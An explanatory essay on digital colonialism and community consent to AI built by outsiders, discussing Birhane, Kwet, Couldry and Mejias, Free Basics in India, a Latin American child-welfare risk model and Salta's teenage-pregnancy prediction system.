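# Digital colonialism and community consent to externally built AI

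## What it means to impose AI on a community

Externally built AI is AI that people outside a community design and control, and that is then used on the community or offered to it. The outsiders may be a foreign company, a university, a charity, or the community's own national government working with any of these. Much of this AI is labelled "AI for good", meaning that its sponsors present it as an answer to social problems such as poverty, disease or school dropout. Critics use the term "digital colonialism" to claim that foreign control of a society's digital systems and data repeats features of colonial rule. Two narrower questions arise whether or not that comparison holds. Did the people concerned have any say? If they had none but the system worked, how much does that matter?

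Building such systems takes computing power, data and trained staff, and a few countries have most of all three. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the United States has almost half the world's data centres, while only 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. They argue that poorer countries have to adopt AI that others designed for other conditions. "Have to" is a little strong, since a government that buys a foreign system has usually chosen to buy it, but the people it governs often have no say in the decision.

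Rich countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that many courts, schools and welfare offices lack the data or staff to train their own model, so they take a public model or buy one from a vendor. The vendor's performance figures usually come from a different population.

### How a predictive model is made

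A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a score, usually an estimate of how likely some event is. A computer works out the formula from training data, which are past records of whether the event, called the target, happened. Someone then sets a threshold, the score at which officials act, and deployment begins when officials apply the formula to real people. At each step, someone makes a choice for the people the model will affect.

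A national child-welfare system in Latin America shows all four. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020, and they describe the audit in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026) without naming the country. The model scores 3.9 million children, and every month local childhood offices in pilot areas receive a list of those at highest risk of having their rights violated.

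The training data came from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Of the 280 variables, 40 describe the mother and 15 the father, so the designers in effect decided that a mother's circumstances matter more to a child's risk than a father's. Migrant children often lack a national identity number, so they are probably missing from many of the records. The model rated children with citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, although the foreign children were plausibly in more danger.

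The target was harder because no register lists violations of children's rights. The developers needed a stand-in, and out of five candidates they chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, because the model could predict it best. A child who suffers badly but never comes to the agency's attention therefore counts in the data as a child who was fine. More data cannot fix this, because it only gives a closer fit to the flawed target, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. The same problem occurs in wealthy health systems. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a product from the US company Optum that used the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed, which understates the needs of anyone who has trouble getting care.

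The threshold in the child-welfare system was the top 5 per cent of scores. The model's headline accuracy figure, 0.94, is roughly the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. That figure describes ranking in general, not performance at the threshold, where the model identified 73 per cent of the children who were in fact separated. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated, or about 300 in 100,000. For every 100,000 children, the offices would receive 5,000 names, including some 220 of those 300 children and nearly 4,800 who would not have been separated. The list would miss the other 80. Whether this is acceptable depends on what follows a listing, such as an offer of help or an investigation, and the families have more at stake in that judgement than the developers do.

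Outsiders need not keep this choice to themselves. Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, has alert thresholds that each hospital's medical team negotiates. (Doctors are not patients, of course. Eticas audited this system too, and found that it underestimated the risk to women aged 18 to 39.)

Deployment extends a model to people who were not in its training data. The developers of the child-welfare model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, from training and testing, yet the system scores these children every month. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem in the United States with the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is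 less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the risk thresholds are badly wrong and courts detain too many people.

A community that first hears of a model at deployment can still argue about the threshold, but it can hardly change what the model predicts, because that would mean building the model again. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty, because a chatbot's makers choose its training texts, and thus which languages it handles well, long before a particular community uses it.

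### Community, Indigenous Peoples, Global South

"Community" has several meanings. *Insights from the development of an online toolkit*, a paper on health research along the US–Mexico border, cites an official American definition that covers a geographic area, a group with shared interests, or a feeling of fellowship, and adds that one person can belong to many communities at once. Specialists in tropical disease usually define a community by location because infections spread locally. But *The architecture and effect of participation*, a review of community programmes against infectious disease, cautions that neighbours may not share interests or a sense of cohesion, particularly where resources are unequally distributed or ethnic tensions are high.

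The *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) uses "community" to mean the people who bear the brunt of AI's harms, as opposed to those who shape the technology. This is probably the most useful sense for discussing imposed AI, because it picks out whoever has something to lose. But it awkwardly includes groups that are hardly communities in any other sense, such as the 3.9 million children in the child-welfare database. They have no council or territory of their own, and nobody could call a meeting of them.

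"Indigenous Peoples" is a more precise term, but its boundaries are also unclear. No UN body has adopted an official definition, according to the United Nations factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?*, which lists signs instead. The main one is that people identify themselves as indigenous and their community accepts them as members. Others include continuity with the society that lived in a place before colonists or settlers came, strong ties to land, a distinct language and institutions, and a non-dominant position in the country. The Māori of New Zealand and the Maya of Guatemala are clear cases. The factsheet does not give the number of signs a group needs, and it treats "tribes", "adivasi" and "ethnic groups" as practical equivalents. The label can matter a great deal because free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), an Indigenous people's agreement to a project before it starts, is a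 standard for Indigenous Peoples. A poor farming village outside the category may have no equivalent claim.

"Global South" is a political label more than a geographical one. Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, trace it to an American activist writing in 1969 and to a 1980 commission under the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt, which drew a line on the map between richer and poorer countries. India fell in the South although it lies north of the equator. The term now covers some 130 countries, including Malaysia, where price-adjusted income per head is $28,150, and Zambia, where it is $3,250. Bull and Banik (2025), in *The Rebirth of the Global South*, find at least five meanings in use and no agreement on whether China belongs. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which stresses marginalisation and race but still groups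 countries together. Any label for countries misses some questions of consent, because Indigenous Peoples in rich states such as the United States or New Zealand can have AI imposed on them in much the same way, and a ministry in a poor state can be what imposes it.

### Self-determination, and three permissions

Most claims to collective consent rest on the right of self-determination. On 16 December 1966 the United Nations adopted two human rights treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, with the same Article 1. Under that article, quoted here from the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), all peoples have the right of self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic ...". They may also freely dispose of their natural wealth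 and resources, and nobody may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence. States must respect and promote the right. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) interprets the duty to promote it as covering both a state's own peoples and peoples elsewhere who have been unable to exercise the right.

Article 1 has limits as a tool against an unwanted algorithm. It places duties on states, so it binds companies only through what states do. The article leaves "peoples" undefined. Its drafters wrote of natural wealth, and it is debatable whether that includes a people's data. Enforcement is also weak. *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right* describes the ability to bring an international complaint over self-determination as limited. The article also does not specify who must consent before a particular system is introduced in a particular place.

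Permission for an AI project might come from individuals, the community or the state. Individual consent is one person's permission for the use of their own data or for their own treatment. Community permission comes from a person or body with authority to speak for the group, and state permission comes from a ministry, a regulator or a law. Project sponsors often obtain one of these and talk as if they had all three.

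Suppose a foreign charity offers a chatbot to a village clinic. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot advises the nurse.

- The charity goes straight to the patients, and each of them taps "agree". The village council has never heard of the project and the health ministry has not approved it. There is individual consent and nothing else.
- The village assembly debates the chatbot and votes for it. The ministry knows nothing, and when one woman objects, the nurse types in her symptoms regardless. The community has given permission; the woman and the state have not.
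- The ministry signs a contract and instructs every clinic to use the chatbot on every patient. Only the state has agreed.

Medical researchers have dealt with community consent for decades, because some trials assign whole villages to a treatment. For *Protocol-driven primary care and community linkage to reduce all-cause mortality*, a trial in rural Zambia, researchers approached chiefs and headmen, obtained permission from the Ministry of Health, and asked each adult they surveyed for written consent. *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity that covers genetic resources such as plant samples, likewise requires the consent of the providing state and, separately, measures to secure the consent or approval of indigenous communities. The second requirement applies "as appropriate" and under domestic law, which gives the state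 considerable control over how much say a community has.

Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, mostly think that one permission cannot replace another. A community's refusal should keep researchers out, but its agreement only entitles them to ask individuals. Leaders generally have no authority to consent for a member, and permission on behalf of the group makes sense only where a legitimate political authority has the power to give it. Individual consent is also limited when a project affects a whole place, such as by treating its water supply, because a resident who objects has no real way to refuse except by leaving. Kyi and Berjon (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, make a related argument that because people's data are interconnected, the harm often falls on a group. In the village, a patient who declines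 the chatbot still uses a clinic that spent its money on a chatbot instead of a second nurse, and any findings the charity publishes about disease in the village describe her too.

### Forms of imposition

The clearest form of imposition is an AI system that officials use on people. Nobody in the child-welfare database agreed to be scored. Liu and colleagues write that officials in such arrangements have some freedom to act on a recommendation or ignore it, while the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest. Those people need notice, a way to challenge the result, and some power to stop the system.

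Taking data from people can wrong them even if nobody ever runs a model on them. A company might record speakers of a small language and sell the resulting product on another continent. An appeal procedure would not help the speakers, because there is no decision to appeal. They need control over the data, which the CARE Principles, a 2019 standard for governing Indigenous data, are meant to provide.

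Imposition is hardest to judge when people accept a product because they have no practical alternative. Their clicking "agree" means little in that case. But poverty narrows almost every choice a poor person makes, and if that alone turned an offer into an imposition, no one could offer poor people anything without imposing on them. It seems better to ask whether introducing the product took alternatives away. A farming chatbot adds an option in a district that never had an agricultural adviser. If the government dismissed the advisers to pay for the chatbot, farmers lost an option, and their use of the chatbot is poor evidence that they wanted it.

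One project can involve all of these at once, so the name for it matters less than the facts. *Envisioning Communities* offers a precedent for how to collect them. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) argues that the communities an AI system affects should be the judges of whether it does good, and supplies guiding questions for researchers. Four questions will do for comparing cases:

- Who asked for the system? A request from a ministry is not a request from the people whom the ministry wants to score.
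- Who built it, and so chose the target and the training data?
- Who could refuse, and at what cost? A right to refuse is worth little if it means losing medical care.
- What happened to the people it was meant to help?

Where a system was built does not determine whether it was imposed, since a community may ask for a foreign system and a government may impose a home-grown one. Some people may also benefit from a system they had no chance to refuse.

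The last question is usually the hardest to answer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite 234 known algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments across the Global South in ten years. Eticas makes its living from this work and has an interest in more of it being done, but even if the count were several times higher, most systems would remain unexamined. The institutions that commissioned Eticas's child-welfare report never published it, and the auditors do not know whether anyone acted on it.

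Accuracy would not settle the matter anyway. Liu and colleagues compare two American attempts to keep students from dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's statewide early-warning system for schools found weak effects or none.

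## The argument that imported AI colonises, and its critics

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane (2020) argues that Western technology companies are gaining the kind of hold over African societies that colonial governments once had, but through software and infrastructure instead of force. She calls this algorithmic colonisation. She objects to a business model in which distant companies decide what Africa's problems are and make money from solving them. She does not reject AI itself, or even AI from the West, and she praises a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

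### Birhane's case

Birhane argues that governments led the old colonialism and companies lead the new one, although she grants that the two depend on each other. Her main example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was mapping population density across most of Africa, partly from satellite images. Facebook presented the map as humanitarian aid and a way to connect people to the internet. Birhane objects that the company gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge of the continent's population, and that its language repeats the old colonial claim that outsiders know what Africans need. Her complaint about presumption is fair, and it would be more serious if governments came to depend on the map. But the map is weak evidence of domination, because it does not stop anyone from making another.

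Companies treat social problems as technical ones. Lenders treat poverty as a shortage of credit, and the shortage of credit as a shortage of data about borrowers, so they collect people's browsing history, likes and locations. Birhane notes that Branch and Tala, two of the most prominent lending apps in Kenya, operate from California, and that the British company Vodafone controls 40 per cent of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, which made a profit of $620 million in 2019. She concludes that the industry profits from keeping the poorest in debt. Her figures show where the money goes, but she relies on other critics of microcredit for evidence that borrowers end up poorer. Safaricom's profit also includes what it earns from ordinary calls and data. The Kenyan government owns 35 per cent of the company, so it shares responsibility for anything Safaricom does wrong.

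Birhane also argues that a product reflects its makers' values, including their idea of what counts as a problem. She cites research comparing breast cancer screening in rich countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. It found that mammograms, a success in the West, do little to reduce deaths in Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Examination by hand works better for them. This supports her point about AI only by analogy, but the analogy is a good one, because a model trained on patients in one place can fail in another for the same reasons.

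McKenna and Tshuma (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Insidious by Design*. They gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, most of them asking the chatbot to finish a story about a person with a South African name. "Nompilo Tshuma", the name of one of the researchers, produced a character in a poor area whose family had made sacrifices for her. "Schalk", an Afrikaner man's name, produced a student with a bursary and an engineering society to join. The study is small, and the researchers judged the stories themselves. A chatbot that places Nompilo in a poor area may also be repeating a true statistic about South Africa. Still, a pupil called Nompilo who uses one of these chatbots at school gets a narrower picture of her future than a pupil called Schalk, without anyone at her school having chosen this.

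The last part of the argument is that imports hold back local industry. Birhane cites a claim that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, and that Nigerian developers are left making add-ons for foreign packages. The figure comes from a campaign group and covers all software, of which AI would have been a tiny part. The cause could also run the other way, with Nigerians importing software because few local firms make it. Birhane also says that foreign lending apps damage older local ways of borrowing, which is plausible, but she gives no data.

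Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Birhane notes that Lagos, Nairobi and Addis Ababa have their own technology districts, and that the people who run them, from both inside and outside the continent, are just as eager to reduce social problems to things an algorithm can fix. If so, part of her complaint is about a way of thinking, which buying locally built AI would not change.

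### What is taken, and by whom

Other writers use similar language to make different accusations. Michael Kwet, who was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, is concerned with ownership. In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet (2019) uses South Africa to argue that the United States is reinventing colonialism through its companies' control of software, hardware and network connections, which lets them collect rent and watch their users. In a passage that the Institute of Race Relations (2019) quotes, he writes, "Instead of the conquest of land, Big tech corporations are colonising digital technology".

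Kwet's *Digital colonialism*, a later essay with the same main title, explains the mechanism more clearly. Free software licences let anyone study a program, change it and pass it on, which should suit a poor country. But those rights are of little use when the program runs on a company's servers, as cloud services do, because the user never controls the machine. In South Africa, Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and proposed that the national department collect data on pupils from school into adulthood. Children who learn on one company's products may prefer them for life, and some will become the country's programmers. Kwet argues that South Africans therefore lose control of the means of computing to American companies backed by the American state.

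Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias think that companies are taking something more basic. Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, and again in their 2019 book *The Costs of Connection*, treat the conversion of daily life into data for profit as a seizure of resources comparable to the seizure of land that began European colonialism. Earlier writers had offered "data colonialism" as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. Since people everywhere have lives that companies can record, this colonialism can happen anywhere, in London as well as in Lagos, though they expect it to do most harm where the older kind left its mark. They name two centres of power, the West and China. (Māori language technologists have brought a charge of this sort against Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model.)

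Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, are milder, perhaps because two of the three worked at the AI company DeepMind. They look in algorithms for "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One of their first examples, which involved no foreign power, is Optum's formula, which treated cost as a measure of need and passed over Black patients. They sort the problems into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession, according to the summary in RealKM's *Decolonial AI* (2021). Their remedies include "reverse tutelage", in which the people who build AI learn from those at the margins.

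In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) complain that Kwet's theory could be renamed "global surveillance capitalism" in a formerly colonised setting, and that it neglects how colonialism shaped what people count as knowledge. They describe Mohamed and colleagues as reformers who want fairer algorithms but do not object to the wider extraction of data.

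Two invented cases show how these critics disagree. Suppose a Kenyan company builds a lending app, runs it on its own servers in Nairobi and scores Kenyan borrowers on their phone data. Kwet would presumably find no colonialism in it, because no foreigner owns it. Couldry and Mejias would still call it colonial, because the company turns people's lives into data for profit. Mohamed and colleagues would ask whether the scores repeat a ranking of ethnic groups left over from British rule. Birhane would dislike the app but could not criticise it as Western. Suppose, in the second case, that an American company gives Kenyan schools a closed-source program that collects no data. Kwet would object to the schools' dependence on the company, while Couldry and Mejias would have little to criticise.

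The difference matters because each accusation calls for a different remedy. If the problem is foreign ownership, a government can build or buy its own systems, but that doesn't help people who object to the recording itself.

### Free Basics in India

Indians had this argument in public in 2015 and 2016, over a Facebook service called Free Basics. It let people use certain online services without paying for the data, a practice called zero-rating. Facebook launched it in India in February 2015, under the name Internet.org, with the phone operator Reliance Communications. Reliance's subscribers could open a few dozen simplified websites for free, including news, health information, job listings and Facebook itself, but paid the usual price for the rest of the internet. Facebook set the technical rules for the sites, and the traffic passed through its servers.

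Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, compared the service to a public library, which does not hold every book but still does a great deal of good. Indian campaigners for net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike, answered that Facebook would become the gatekeeper for the poorest users. They also argued that Indian start-ups outside the free list could not compete with the companies on it. Several Indian companies, including the travel site Cleartrip, left the service in April 2015.

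The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India had opened a broader consultation on internet services that March, and campaigners sent it more than a million emails. On 9 December it published a second paper, asking whether operators should be allowed to charge different prices for different content. Facebook advertised heavily and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. The regulator complained that these messages did not answer its questions, and that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". The campaigners had also used prepared emails, but theirs addressed the questions.

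On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data based on content, with fines of up to 5 million rupees. It made exceptions for emergencies and for closed networks not connected to the internet. Its main reason was that many Indians had yet to go online, and an operator that chose what they could see for free would shape their knowledge and outlook. It also worried about small websites that could not strike deals with operators. It decided against judging each offer separately, which would have been slow and favoured companies with money for lawyers.

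Marc Andreessen, an American investor on Facebook's board, responded to the ruling by tweeting that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India for decades, and asking why it should stop now. He deleted the message and apologised, and Zuckerberg disowned it. By then Andreessen had probably done more than any scholar to link the word "colonialism" with the affair. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India the same week. Kwet (2019) later listed the cancellation among the struggles over Silicon Valley's expansion in *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South*.

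The regulator's reasons, however, do not depend on colonialism. It objected to private gatekeepers, whether Indian or American, and its rule applied equally to Indian operators, including Airtel, which had announced its own zero-rating scheme. The outcome also counts against a literal comparison with colonial rule, since British India could not have expelled a British company by publishing a regulation. But the consultation was a poor guide to what the intended users wanted, because people without an internet connection were unlikely to email responses, and both Facebook and the campaigners spoke on their behalf.

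Free Basics continued elsewhere. In *Digital Power Dynamics*, an NYU interview, the communication researcher Toussaint Nothias cites a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* report on internal Facebook documents. It said that, because of technical faults, people in poor countries whom Facebook had promised free access were paying a total of about $7.8 million a month for the year from July 2020. Facebook did not plan these charges, but they fell on people who could least afford them. Nothias also spent months using a VPN, software that makes a computer appear to be in another country, to find out where Facebook offered the service. India's regulator could demand answers from Facebook, but a researcher or a small country with a weak regulator may have no way to get them.

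### Colonialism without conquest

Several critics share the worries about technology companies but think "colonialism" is the wrong word for what the companies do. The Latin American media scholars Segura and Waisbord object that data collection involves no brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" describes it better. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial rule never had a single method. They argue that as it became established, colonisers used law and scientific record-keeping to do much of what they had first done by violence. In their view, the rule was colonial because a few people claimed the whole world's resources and presented that claim as simply rational.

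Couldry and Mejias seem to concede a good deal in this reply. By their own account, the violence came first, and the clerks and surveyors worked in territory that soldiers had already taken. It does not follow that clerks without soldiers amount to colonialism. Couldry and Mejias admit the difference and say that nobody should expect history to repeat itself exactly. Whether the remaining likeness is enough depends on what made colonialism wrong, and philosophers disagree about that.

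Segura and Waisbord also doubt that the theory fits Latin America, where digital infrastructure has lagged for half a century. The reply to this objection is stronger, because American companies are paying for internet connections in the region and have offered machine learning to its welfare services, as Microsoft did with its system for predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina.

The historian Quinn Slobodian also criticises the argument in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, and one of his objections concerns consent. Couldry and Mejias like to compare a website's terms and conditions to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people in a language they could not understand, telling them to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face enslavement. Slobodian grants that clicking "agree" is also an empty sort of consent. But he argues that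 colonised people could hardly fail to notice colonial rule, whereas most people learn that a company is harvesting their data only when someone tells them.

He also points out that more than half of Americans own shares in the large technology companies, often through a pension, and so profit from the harvesting of their own data. This is a serious problem for Couldry and Mejias's claim that data colonialism can happen to anyone anywhere. It is a much weaker objection to Birhane's argument, because a Kenyan who borrows through Tala is unlikely to have an American pension invested in these companies.

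Slobodian accepts that talk of empire can move people to act, but he doubts that it explains much that "transnational corporate power" does not. India's experience fits this view rather well, since the accusation of colonialism made headlines but the regulator did not use it in its decision.

### Who denies whose agency

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell University, made a more fundamental objection in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He accepts decolonisation in its original sense, in which a colony becomes a self-governing country. He objects to a second sense, in which a former colony must also rid itself of every idea, language and institution that its colonisers brought. He argues that this second sense attributes so much to colonialism that the concept no longer explains anything, and that it denies African agency. Africans adopted modern ideas such as representative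 government and reworked them for their own purposes, often in opposition to their colonial rulers, and Táíwò thinks it insulting to treat those ideas as the property of Europe.

His subject is mostly philosophy and politics, but the argument applies fairly easily to software. A Kenyan nurse who uses an American chatbot may have tried it, compared it with the alternatives and decided that it helps. Whether she was right doesn't depend on where the engineers lived. The sociologist Antonio Casilli had already made a similar complaint about digital technology in 2017. According to Couldry and Mejias, he warned that loose talk of colonialism treats formerly colonised countries as if they could only be victims, unable to change or act for themselves.

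Birhane can answer part of this criticism. She addresses much of her paper to African policymakers, developers and young people, and asks them to find out who benefits from a system before they import it, which assumes that they can act. She also does not want Africans to reject a tool merely because of where it came from.

Her argument has difficulty accounting for people who have looked at the tools and want them. At a large technology conference in Tangier in 2019, attended by ministers and officials from more than 65 countries, most of them African or Asian, she found delegates racing to digitise Africa and applauding each new application. She reads this as blind faith, but it is also fairly good evidence that many governments want the technology. An outsider who dismissed their wishes so quickly would sound rather colonial.

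Birhane's better reply is that ministers do not bear the risk, so a government's enthusiasm does not answer the concerns of those who do. Enrolment in Kenya's planned national biometric identity scheme, for example, required documents that members of some minorities had long struggled to get, so the scheme threatened to shut them out of jobs and business registration.

The wishes of ordinary users are harder to discount. Slobodian complains that critics leave out the pleasure and convenience people get from their phones, and asks what follows if people do not want to be liberated. One possible answer is that users were misinformed or had no alternative, but that would have to be shown case by case. Birhane offers no evidence about what borrowers think of Branch or Tala, and Slobodian, whose examples are mostly American, offers none about Africa. A survey of borrowers would advance this part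 of the debate more than another theory would.

### Chinese suppliers and local elites

Birhane's thesis is about Western companies, but several of her examples involve other actors. The facial recognition system in Harare came from China. The Kenyan identity scheme was a government project. In Johannesburg a private company, Vumacam, runs a network of cameras whose software flags "unusual behaviour", and the people it flags are mostly Black and often manual labourers. Birhane has good reason to connect that to apartheid, but apartheid was the policy of a South African government.

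Kwet argues that China is a distant second to the United States. He cites figures that put American companies' share of world profits at 76 per cent in software and IT services and 63 per cent in technology hardware, compared with 10 and 6 per cent for Chinese companies. He says most Chinese technology companies dominate only at home, with exceptions such as Huawei in 5G equipment and Hikvision in cameras. The figures are now several years old, and even if they still hold, global profit shares make no difference to someone in Harare whose face is in a database that runs on Chinese equipment. Surveillance cameras, one of Kwet's exceptions, are also among the systems people have most reason to fear.

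Couldry and Mejias avoid this problem by counting China as a colonial power in its own right. But the charge of colonialism then has less to do with Europe's former empires, and that link gave it much of its force.

The involvement of local elites is a weaker objection to the theory than it seems. Slobodian explains that empires usually ruled through local intermediaries, whom historians call compradors, because it was cheaper than sending officials. Reliance Communications could be seen as a comprador in the Free Basics affair, and so could a ministry that signs a contract without consulting its citizens. The objection therefore works only against a crude version of the theory in which all the colonisers are foreign. But local involvement does affect whom to hold responsible, since voters in a democracy can remove a minister but have no such power over a company in California.

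### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Scholars in fields as different as law, anthropology and computer science arrived at versions of the colonial critique at about the same time. In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) attributes this to important historical precedents and to digital rights activists in the Global South, who had been developing and spreading the critique for about a decade before he wrote. He also proposes a typology of six core features to organise the competing terms. This history weakens Táíwò's objection that the idea denies the agency of people in poorer countries, since some of those people did much to develop it. It is weaker evidence of public opinion, because activists are seldom typical of the public. Nothias is himself somewhat critical of the idea, and a University of Leeds seminar on the same history, *Digital (de)-colonialism*, was to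 examine blind spots and contradictions in the calls to decolonise technology, according to its abstract.

Slobodian wants governments to do more. His title refers to the 1955 conference at Bandung, in Indonesia, where newly independent Asian and African states looked for a path between the Cold War powers. He wants a digital version, in which states build enough capacity to bargain with American and Chinese companies, and cites Brazil's push for domestic data centres and its legal fight with Elon Musk's platform X as a start. He says critics of digital colonialism are wary of this, partly because China is the most successful example and uses its control to censor, and partly because they expect local elites to capture whatever the state gains. The second worry is more pressing for a community inside such a state.

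Some of the newest work tests a particular community's complaint rather than arguing from theory. Parents in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, told researchers that YouTube was teaching their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) set up simulated users, some of which behaved like children, and recorded what YouTube showed them. Research assistants from a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. The results supported the parents' complaint. YouTube favoured Russian even when the team searched equally in both languages, and more so for topics that interest children. A simulated child who had watched a run of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a user with no viewing history. The results were similar in a village where people rarely speak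 Russian.

It is hard to say who the coloniser is here, because the company is American, the language is Russian, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone at YouTube wanted this result. The pattern also does not hold in all former colonies. When Escher and colleagues repeated the exercise in Algeria, which France ruled until 1962, the most frequent recommendations were recitations of the Quran, not videos in French. The Kyrgyz parents still had a grievance, whether or not it amounts to colonialism, and the team looked for things they could do without waiting for YouTube to change. One was to have children share a device with older relatives, which significantly reduced the proportion of Russian videos.

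## Predicting teenage pregnancy in Salta, Argentina

Salta is a poor and largely rural province in northern Argentina, bordering Bolivia and Paraguay. In 2018 its governor announced that the province could predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers, using a system it had developed with Microsoft. Teenage pregnancy was a real problem in Salta, where mothers under 19 had 4,914 babies in 2017, more than 18 per cent of all births, according to Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos*. The problem persists, and *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a study by the United Nations Population Fund, describes girls in the province who mostly did not choose motherhood or could not prevent it.

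### The survey and the announcement

The system belonged to the province's Ministry of Early Childhood, which called it the Plataforma Tecnológica de Intervención Social (Technological Platform for Social Intervention). The Eticas Foundation dates the partnership with Microsoft to June 2017 and lists two tools, one for teenage pregnancy and one for school dropout. The partners presented them at a Microsoft event in Buenos Aires on 20 March 2018, but few people noticed until 11 April, when the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, appeared on a popular television programme. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) quotes his claim that technology could show five or six years ahead, by name and address, "which girls are 86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". Congress began hearings on legalising abortion that week. Urtubey opposed legalisation, and the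 programme put him on a split screen beside protesters who supported it.

The data came from a survey that the province and several charities carried out in low-income parts of the city of Salta in 2016 and 2017. It covered just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The data set recorded each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disabilities and neighbourhood, the number of people in her home, whether the bathroom had hot water, whether the head of the household had dropped out of school, and whether she was or had been pregnant. It contained no information on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence, and the ministry did not ask boys or men for the same information.

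These gaps limited what any model could learn. A model could connect a pregnancy with a lack of hot water but not with the man responsible, and it could not distinguish between two 14-year-olds in identical houses even if a relative was abusing one of them. *What Artificial Intelligence is hiding* (Balmaceda, Pedace and Schleider, 2023) points out that every pregnancy in a young girl, and many in older teenagers, results from rape.

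Microsoft described the information as voluntarily given, but for girls who were minors, the surveyors asked the head of the household for consent. Balmaceda and colleagues think the girls themselves probably did not know. The questions touched on a girl's sexual history, and the adult giving permission might be the person she most needed protection from. In May 2018, the case of a ten-year-old in Salta whose stepfather had raped her became national news because she faced obstacles in getting an abortion.

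The ministry also worked outside the city. In a 2017 interview the minister, Carlos Abeleira, and his brother Pablo, the ministry's technology coordinator, described "territorial agents" who visited homes, interviewed people and recorded their GPS positions. Other staff checked the results against photographs, video and sound recordings. The agents were then covering an area 112 times the size of the city of Buenos Aires that had only 35,000 inhabitants. Most of the inhabitants were Wichí, an Indigenous people of about 50,000 who have lost much of their land to cattle ranches and soybean farms. During the interview Abeleira showed the journalist a record he had picked at random, so he is very unlikely to have asked permission from its subject, a pregnant 16-year-old. The record listed her medical treatments, her schooling and the water she drank.

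It is unclear how much of the Wichí data went into the pregnancy model. Pablo Abeleira said the tools relied mainly on data from the city. If the ministry also scored Wichí girls, it used a model trained mostly on girls who lived quite differently.

### What the university laboratory found

In July 2018 the Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (LIAA) at the University of Buenos Aires published a critique of the system. Peña and Varon (2019) explain in *Decolonising AI* that the laboratory could do this because a Microsoft engineer had posted the method on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The method was a boosted decision tree. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether a girl is over 15 and whether her house has hot water. Boosting adds more trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. With enough trees, a model can fit the peculiarities of individual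 girls, including those due to chance.

For this reason, developers test a model on people who were not in its training data. LIAA found that the data used to test the Salta model were not separate from its training data.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is tested on 100 girls, half of whom have been pregnant, so that tossing a coin would get about 50 right. The model has in effect memorised its training data and is right about every girl in it, but it is right about only 65 in 100 other girls. If all the girls in the test are new, the model scores 65 per cent. If 60 of them were also in the training data, it gets those 60 right, plus 26 of the other 40, and scores 86 per cent. When the ministry uses it on girls outside the survey, it will still be right only 65 per cent of the time. The numbers in this example were chosen to match Urtubey's figure. LIAA's finding means that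 the reported results were too high, but we cannot tell from it by how much.

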